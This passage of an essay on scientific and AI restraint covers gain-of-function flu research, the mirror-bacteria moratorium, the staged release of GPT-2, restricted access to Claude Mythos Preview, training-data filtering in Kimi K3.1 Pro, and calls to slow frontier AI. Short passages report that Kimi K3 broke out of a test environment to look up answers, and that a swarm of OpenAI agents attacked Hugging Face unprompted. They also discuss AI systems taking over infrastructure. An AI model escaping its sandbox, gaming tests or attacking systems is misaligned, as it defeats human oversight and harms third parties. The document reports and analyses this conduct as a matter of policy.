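While Pekosz's seasonal flu research was on hold, NIH was paying for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there made hybrid viruses and tested them in mice. NIH decided that the pause didn't cover the grant, but required the institute to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original. Critics cited by Reason (2025) say the Wuhan work was exactly the kind of research the pause should have stopped.

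Senator Rand Paul and Fauci shouted at each other about the project in a 2021 hearing. Epstein thinks they were using "gain-of-function" in different senses. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, and Fauci meant work that required the special review. NIH says the project's viruses were too different from the covid virus to have given rise to it, and nobody has definitive evidence of where the pandemic began. NIH both funded the research and decided whether the pause applied to it. The rules were loose enough that Epstein considers its decision a permissible reading of them.

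The pause also didn't bind researchers who could work without federal money. The US executive branch can't regulate privately funded research unless a law authorises it to, and Congress hasn't passed one for these experiments. Only a handful of the dozen or so laboratories Imperiale counted were in the United States. Some of those abroad depended on American grants, as Fouchier had, but others could seek funding from their own governments. When the three flu researchers called for an end to the voluntary moratorium, they said that some countries had already met the conditions for resuming. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for a common international approach, which still doesn't exist.

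The 2026 policy covers a little more. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must report any dangerous gain-of-function work funded by other sources. A company with no federal funding is only strongly encouraged to follow similar rules and warned that it may not qualify for federal money later.

A funder can still stop a lot of research when most of the people able to do it need its money, as both ferret laboratories did in 2011. But if scientists can't tell what the funder has forbidden, it stops the wrong research. Lakdawala gave up experiments that nobody had banned, while a scientist who interprets the same rules more loosely can carry on. The dangerous experiments are then left to the scientists who worry least about them, as in the unilateralist's curse.

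## Mirror bacteria: stopping before anyone can build them

Flu researchers paused their work only after two laboratories had made the viruses. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries asked their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build one, feared it might infect people, animals and plants that had no defence against it. Hardly anyone now proposes building one soon, but scientists disagree about how dangerous it would be and how much of the research leading towards it should also stop.

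### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things almost always use only one form. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Molecules in a cell work by fitting together, so a mirror-image protein usually can't work with its natural partners, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. But it should fit the mirror images of those partners, so a bacterium with every molecule reversed should function like the original.

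Evolution can't produce a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse the handedness of a cell's molecules all at once. If a laboratory made one, it could probably find food outside the laboratory, since some nutrients have no handedness and some ordinary bacteria can live on those alone.

The immune system might not notice a mirror bacterium. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered what happens earlier in an infection. The first cells to respond detect an invader with chiral receptors and grab it with chiral proteins, so the body might never get as far as making antibodies. Some experiments support this worry by showing that mirror proteins resist being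 cut into the fragments that immune cells show each other and don't reliably provoke antibodies.

Other organisms might not stop it either. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species with few predators, and keep reinfecting people, livestock and crops.

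Other life can't keep an organism in check if it can't infect or eat that organism. Enthusiasts had nevertheless seen mirror life's isolation as a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would be a self-contained sandbox for experiments because it wouldn't interact with the rest of life.

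### The people who changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger in 1992, when another team made the first mirror-image protein, but few people took it seriously because a whole mirror organism seemed remote. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. He recalled that nobody in the room specialized in immunology or infectious disease.

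The foundation awarded $4 million that year to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe supported related work. The New York Times (2024) quotes one of the American researchers, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, on the idea's appeal: "we would have made a second tree of life".

People outside these projects raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy, a funder that studies catastrophic risks and is now called Coefficient Giving, paid Kevin Esvelt of MIT to look into biosecurity, including mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt shared his concerns with David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By late 2023 a larger group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, but they were unable to do so.

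Adamala, who had shared the foundation's first grant, stopped working towards a mirror cell. Glass had spent much of two decades learning to build ordinary synthetic cells, and came to fear that this work "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe". Adamala, Glass and Church all signed the group's article in *Science*, as did Thomas Inglesby, who had helped calculate the risks of the flu experiments.

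### What they asked others not to build

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues say that no one should permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also want to prevent the creation of two of the main components, a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring purchases of some specialised materials. They would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

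Adamala and colleagues oppose building even a mirror bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory. This safeguard can fail through evolution or human error, and others could remove it or repeat the work without it. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect a few places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. According to Hanks, the technical report accompanying the article warns that vulnerable species could go extinct.

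They judged the capability to be at least a decade away. Later estimates are similar but vague. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives ten to 50 years. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, still gives ten to 30 years.

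### Two years of meetings and statements

The authors set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to organise further discussion. In 2025 scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, and planned to meet again in Singapore in autumn 2026. One document from the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar says that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks aren't severe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

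Some funders have acted on the warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

International bodies have mostly issued warnings. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines. The authors had briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments and the UN before they published, but this doesn't seem to have led to a binding ban anywhere. Paul-Enguerrand Fady,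 of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't at least declared a moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life, which he called "a simple ask".

### Doubts about the danger

Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doesn't expect mirror organisms soon and isn't sure they would be a threat. He told Ornes that this is "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity. But he wants scientists to study it because so much is unknown.

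Two biological facts make the worst outcome less certain than some headlines suggest, though neither shows that an infected animal would survive. Glycans, a type of carbohydrate, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, some of them on microbes that cause disease, and the immune system can recognise both. Adamala and colleagues also acknowledge that a mirror bacterium would be worse than its natural rivals at using chiral food.

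Esvelt replies that no one has made a serious attempt to refute the hypothesis. That is partly because the decisive experiment would require the organism itself. Researchers can still remove some of the uncertainty by testing parts of the claim with separate mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Fady's centre has simulated how existing antibiotics would interact with mirror targets and found that few would work. It has also listed laboratory experiments on whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. The National Science Foundation's *Probing the Interactions of Mirror DNA with Cellular Machinery using Cell-Free Systems* describes a grant for studying how mirror DNA behaves among natural molecules.

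Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that may produce medicines. Mirror-image drugs are less likely to provoke an immune response, and the body breaks them down slowly, so a patient might need fewer doses.

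If Zhu is right about the timing, we would lose almost nothing by banning the organism, since nobody could make it anyway. His objection is much stronger against a ban on components, because laboratories could use some of them now or fairly soon. Imperiale, who sat on the board that reviewed the ferret papers, and his colleague Casadevall drew a similar distinction in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026). They concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

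A few scientists still see a case for making mirror bacteria. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that most discussion has focused on the dangers. At a symposium of the Biophysical Society of Japan, one speaker presented estimates of the economic value of mirror drugs and materials such as mirror silk, and argued that making mirror life would speed up their development. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that other speakers covered the risks and how to govern them.

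### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone would allow single mirror molecules and forbid a living mirror bacterium. People disagree about the steps in between, especially about building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than chemists can, but it would also be a critical ingredient of a mirror cell.

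Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a tool for making molecules and a living organism, and wants to develop the tool. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if no one ever put them into a living or synthetic cell.

Fady's compromise keeps the medical benefit, but it relies on every later user of the ribosome keeping the promise. Adamala's line leaves more time to respond if somebody crosses it, but it gives up a useful tool to avoid a danger that may be decades away. It is unclear how many medicines would be lost as a result. Adamala and colleagues say chemists can make mirror molecules by other means, and WHO thinks improved chemical methods could meet the need. If chemical synthesis stays slow and expensive for large proteins, Zhu's side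 will have a stronger argument than it has now.

A rule based on intentions would be simpler, but it would miss part of the problem because research with other aims could make mirror bacteria feasible. Chemists have been making larger mirror molecules to find drugs, while biologists have been learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Glass says the two groups were largely unaware of each other's progress. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report predicted that well-intentioned research would lead to mirror bacteria by default if nobody raised concerns. Geneticists in 1974 could name two types of experiment and stop them, but with mirror bacteria the experiment that everyone agrees to forbid comes last, when most of the difficult work may already be done.

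### Why agreement came more easily

The replacement argument is weak here because the scientists who issued the warning don't believe any researchers are actively trying to make mirror bacteria, Ireland reports. No company sells a product that depends on them. A scientist who stops now gives up only a plan, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their viruses and submitted papers to journals.

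The cost also makes mirror bacteria easier to stop. The estimated half a billion dollars is 125 times the National Science Foundation's 2019 award, so even a determined laboratory would need money from a government or a very rich patron. A few large funders can therefore block most attempts by refusing to fund them. Only a small number of groups have the skills, and some of their leaders signed the warning.

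A mirror bacterium would also harm whoever released it. A country could not keep it out of its own fields and hospitals, so it would make a poor weapon for anyone who wanted to survive using it. But this deters only people who believe in the danger. The flu viruses in the ferret experiments could also have infected their makers, and the researchers went ahead because they trusted their precautions and thought the results would save lives. The comparison suggests that researchers agree not to build mirror bacteria more because they lack a useful product than because the danger is so large. They have therefore given up little by agreeing so far. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years anyway, so the fact that nobody did is weak evidence that the norm of restraint will hold.

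### What would test the norm

Falling costs are likely to be the first test. The UN board warns that progress on mirror components could make the organism cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might try. If the cost halved every five years, it would fall from $500 million to about $31 million in twenty years.

The unilateralist's curse would also get worse as more groups became able to build a mirror bacterium, and a single mistake might be irreversible. If each group had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it could build one safely, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 6 per cent with three groups and 33 per cent with twenty.

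The group that goes ahead may well have good intentions. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that was "completely safe" because it would be contained. An environmental purpose might win even more sympathy. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) includes a hypothetical mirror bacterium that absorbs carbon dioxide. But Church thinks someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published research.

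A secret state programme would be harder to deal with, since it wouldn't depend on outside funders or on its scientists' reputations abroad. One proposal from RAND's discussions would ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes using polarised light to recognise mirror organisms. That might help contain an outbreak, but it would reveal a violation only once the organism existed. Monitoring purchases could catch an attempt earlier, if suppliers cooperate and the builder can't make the materials in-house.

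Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early for rules. She asks them what signs would show that it is no longer too early, and who is responsible for watching for them.

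## Language models held back or trained without dangerous material

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so researchers give up little by declining to build one. AI companies, however, usually have to decide whether to hold back a language model after they have paid to train it and seen what it can do. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model unusually good at hacking and shared it only with organisations that would use it to repair software. Developers can also try to prevent a dangerous ability by removing the relevant text from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 with a model it was about to give away.

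### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could write another page in fairly natural English. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

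OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, which is the first premise of the replacement argument. It still thought a delay was worthwhile, because it hoped that fewer researchers would reproduce the model if it withheld the code, and that the field would use the time to discuss how such systems might affect society.

Most academics who worked on language were unimpressed by GPT-2. Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that many said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was after publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

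OpenAI then moved to a staged release. The small model released in February had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with researchers who studied misuse. It said that withholding the May model would have achieved little because many other groups could already train something similar.

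### Two students and $50,000 of computing

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size copy. One undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who had free computing time from a Google programme, had announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's review of the episode.

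Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's August release. It scored about as well as the original on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they took most of their code from another university's project. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect fake text.

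Anyone could therefore download a full-size copy of GPT-2 after about six months, although OpenAI withheld its own version for nine. Several groups held back but one released its copy, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Better communication might have helped. The Brown team tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success, while OpenAI complained that it was hard to know whom to talk to at other organisations.

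OpenAI had also made copying easier by announcing that the method worked and describing it in a paper, whereas the physicists of 1940 kept the fission results secret. The price of copying kept falling too. In 2024 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

### Whether the hold prevented harm

Over the nine months, OpenAI and its partners looked for evidence of danger and found some. In a Cornell University study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but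 thought platforms would need a detection rate closer to 99.9 per cent.

These findings concern what people could do with GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone had done it. It admitted it couldn't know about every threat.

Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 for the last three months probably prevented very little misuse. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, and the August model's 6.72. Anyone who wanted to flood a website with fake articles could already use the August model or the copy from Brown. The May model scored 6.07, so withholding the two larger versions until August held back a more noticeable improvement. But if spammers had been waiting for that improvement, somebody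 would probably have caught a few of them using it in the autumn.

### Whether it became a practice

The hold had more effect on other developers. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, adopted a similar staged approach, and so did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with Grover, a model that writes news articles. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. These developers had working systems and could have won attention by releasing them first, so their restraint counts against the claim that somebody will always release a system that others hold back.

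That August, the chipmaker Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2, and by November other developers had released models larger than the one OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI kept to its timetable anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Few companies have since copied the staged release of small, medium and large models. In 2020, OpenAI instead ran GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved customers send it text. This let the company watch for misuse and cut people off, which it can't do once they have their own copies. OpenAI later said this approach had helped it measure and reduce harm, though it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. A company that charges for access also has a commercial reason to keep its model to itself, so concern about misuse explains only part of the change.

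### Chatbots kept back until ChatGPT

For a while, some companies withheld even this kind of access. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

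OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of March 2023 Google had released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and Anthropic was selling Claude. Nobody had shown in those four months that chatbots were safe. But the race had started, so Anthropic could no longer prevent it by withholding Claude, and both Anthropic and Google stood to lose customers to OpenAI.

Anthropic's decision kept one advanced chatbot from the public for perhaps three to six months. Google held back for longer, but its reluctance ended just as quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google has never followed Clearview in the same way, although Clearview sold the kind of face search that Google had withheld. Face search brought Clearview lawsuits and bad publicity, while ChatGPT brought OpenAI a huge number of users, so the temptation to follow OpenAI was much stronger.

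### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

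One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

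Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them were to search their own systems and shared open-source code for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to release equally capable models more widely once its safeguards could block the most dangerous requests, and planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

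This plan was more specific than OpenAI's in 2019. A software company that hears about a flaw in time can fix it permanently, whereas a few more months of discussion wouldn't have made readers much better at spotting fake articles.

### How soon others caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. No one was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

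OpenAI matched this within about three weeks. On 30 April the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished two of ten attempts, and the model did better than Mythos Preview on some shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5.

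An open-weight model took longer to finish the network. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and promised to publish its weights, the trained parameters, by the 27th, 16 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the UK institute and its American counterpart, found that K3 finished the network in one attempt in ten. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The Decoder confirmed that Moonshot later published the weights.

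| Model | Who could use it | Attempts finished | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, April | Paying customers | 2 of 10 | no figure |
| GLM-5.2, June | Anyone, open-weight | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3, July | Anyone, open-weight | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models by July | Paying customers | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

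*Results on The Last Ones in 2026, from the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart.*

Ten attempts are too few to separate these models by the number they finished. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is 30 per cent, an equally good model would finish two or fewer attempts about 38 per cent of the time, and one or none about 15 per cent. K3 is well behind on the average number of steps, which is a more informative measure. K3 also failed all 41 tasks in a separate test of turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into full control over what the program does. The best models succeeded on about 20.

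By July, open-weight models had reached the milestone, but not Mythos Preview's general level. The AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At that pace, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but the institute cautioned that open developers might not repeat the unusually large jump of that April.

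According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater independence, which would explain why OpenAI arrived so quickly. If so, every company trying to improve its models' programming is also making them better at hacking. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster estimate, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

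### What defenders did with the time

Some defenders used the head start. Several partners had been working with Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement, and the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had already fixed the three flaws Anthropic described. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use, so a fix by one of them can protect a very large number of computers at once.

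It is much harder to say how many of the thousands of flaws they fixed. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the repairs it could disclose, but its project page, updated in October, gives no total. Volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software, and a model can find flaws faster than they can check the reports and write repairs.

The organisations most like the institute's simulated network got the least direct help. A small hospital with old software and nobody watching for intruders couldn't apply to use Mythos Preview, and a patch from Microsoft protects it only if somebody installs it. The institute advised such organisations to update their software, control who has access and keep good logs. They could have done this before April, and a few extra months probably didn't lead many of them to change their habits.

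Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many hacking tests but OpenAI still sold it to the public. This is a fair reason to doubt that withholding Mythos Preview from the public prevented a disaster. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against hacking requests, which were switched off when the institute tested the model, so its release doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without safeguards.

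Restricting the model was still worthwhile. Anthropic lost some sales, but the makers of widely used software could start repairs at least a few weeks before any outsider could buy a comparable tool, and several months before criminals could download one. Since 6 October, security professionals outside the original group have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. Amodei has meanwhile concluded that voluntary measures aren't enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites Mythos Preview as proof that the risks have arrived, and calls for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases.

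### Removing dangerous text before training

Restricting access doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, so developers of open-weight models have looked for ways to leave dangerous abilities out. The most direct way is to filter the training data. A developer decides which subjects are dangerous, then has a program score each document by how likely it is to teach them. The developer discards the documents that score above a threshold and trains the model on the rest.

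Most of what a filter removes may be harmless. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the dangerous documents but also discards 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 dangerous ones, misses another 50, and removes 9,990 harmless ones. Losing 1 per cent of the data hardly matters by itself, but the harmless documents lost will tend to be about related subjects, such as ordinary virology, so the model may get worse at those.

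Two studies from 2025 suggest that removing text about dangerous weapons from a model's training data does little damage to its other skills. Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on multiple-choice questions about the subject, with little damage to its other skills. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about such threats and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

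In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Alec Radford, who had been the lead researcher on GPT-2, tried to reduce the harm to neighbouring subjects. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. This reduced the model's medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to the knowledge they wanted to keep. The method worked better on larger models. For the largest, reaching the same level in medicine would have taken about 7,000 times as much computing as it took without the filter. Those models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons, so the figure may not hold for those larger models or for weapons.

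### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of extra training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it didn't want to extend what freely available models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the change as fears of AI-assisted hacking were growing. Moonshot had other reasons to look responsible, since K3 had broken out of a test environment in August to look up the answers online and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

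Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws in real software, the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81 per cent. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by less than ten points, so K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than K3.

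This is probably because hacking depends less on special knowledge than making biological weapons does. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complicated software. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to have that ability too, and the model scored 65.7 per cent on a leading programming test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot probably couldn't have removed much more of the hacking skill without making the model worse at the work its customers wanted.

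The cuts did achieve the narrower aim of not extending what open models could do, at least on Moonshot's test. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, already had an open model that scored 85.7 per cent. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points lower, but would have scored almost five points higher than DeepSeek's model without the cuts. Attackers can still download DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot only avoided giving them a better one. Its restraint will matter more if DeepSeek and the other open developers make similar cuts.

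Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November and has since published them. It can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and further training can sometimes restore an ability that a developer has removed, as happened with the genome model Evo 2.

Removing the ability also makes the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether someone means to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic could leave Mythos Preview's skill intact and choose who used it. Moonshot was giving its model away and couldn't choose who used it, so it had to make the model worse for everyone or not publish it.

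## Slowing the most capable AI systems

Moonshot tried to weaken one skill in a model while improving its other skills as fast as it could. A general slowdown would hold back every skill of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Until 2026, most calls for such a slowdown came from outside the leading companies. Then more than a thousand of those companies' employees asked for a way to slow down together, and several chief executives publicly agreed. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. No rival had announced a matching delay by early December.

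### Outside appeals and a dropped promise

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

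Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the six months to set up inspections and agree on rules, which didn't require a dangerous model to study. Three years later, the companies' own staff were still asking for such measures.

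In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The signers wanted a ban until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely, but the leading companies continued their work.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It reasoned that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This is the version of the replacement argument in which the replacement is worse. It is a serious argument, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, when it adopted the policy. A company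 that will stop only if its rivals do has promised the public very little, since it expects them to continue.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says nobody acts on this fear because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

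They asked the US government to back work with other countries on tools and rules for slowing automated AI research at all leading developers together, rather than asking their own employers to slow down. Such tools would presumably include ways to check what a rival is training, since a company that can't tell whether others are keeping an agreement has a strong reason to break it.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The geneticists' letter of 1974 worked partly because the people best able to ignore it had signed it, and the people best able to ignore this one have signed it too. But the geneticists stopped two types of experiment, whereas the AI employees asked for help in case they needed to stop something later. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that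 the plan would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay borrowed the statement's title and went further, calling on companies to start slowing down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

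He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
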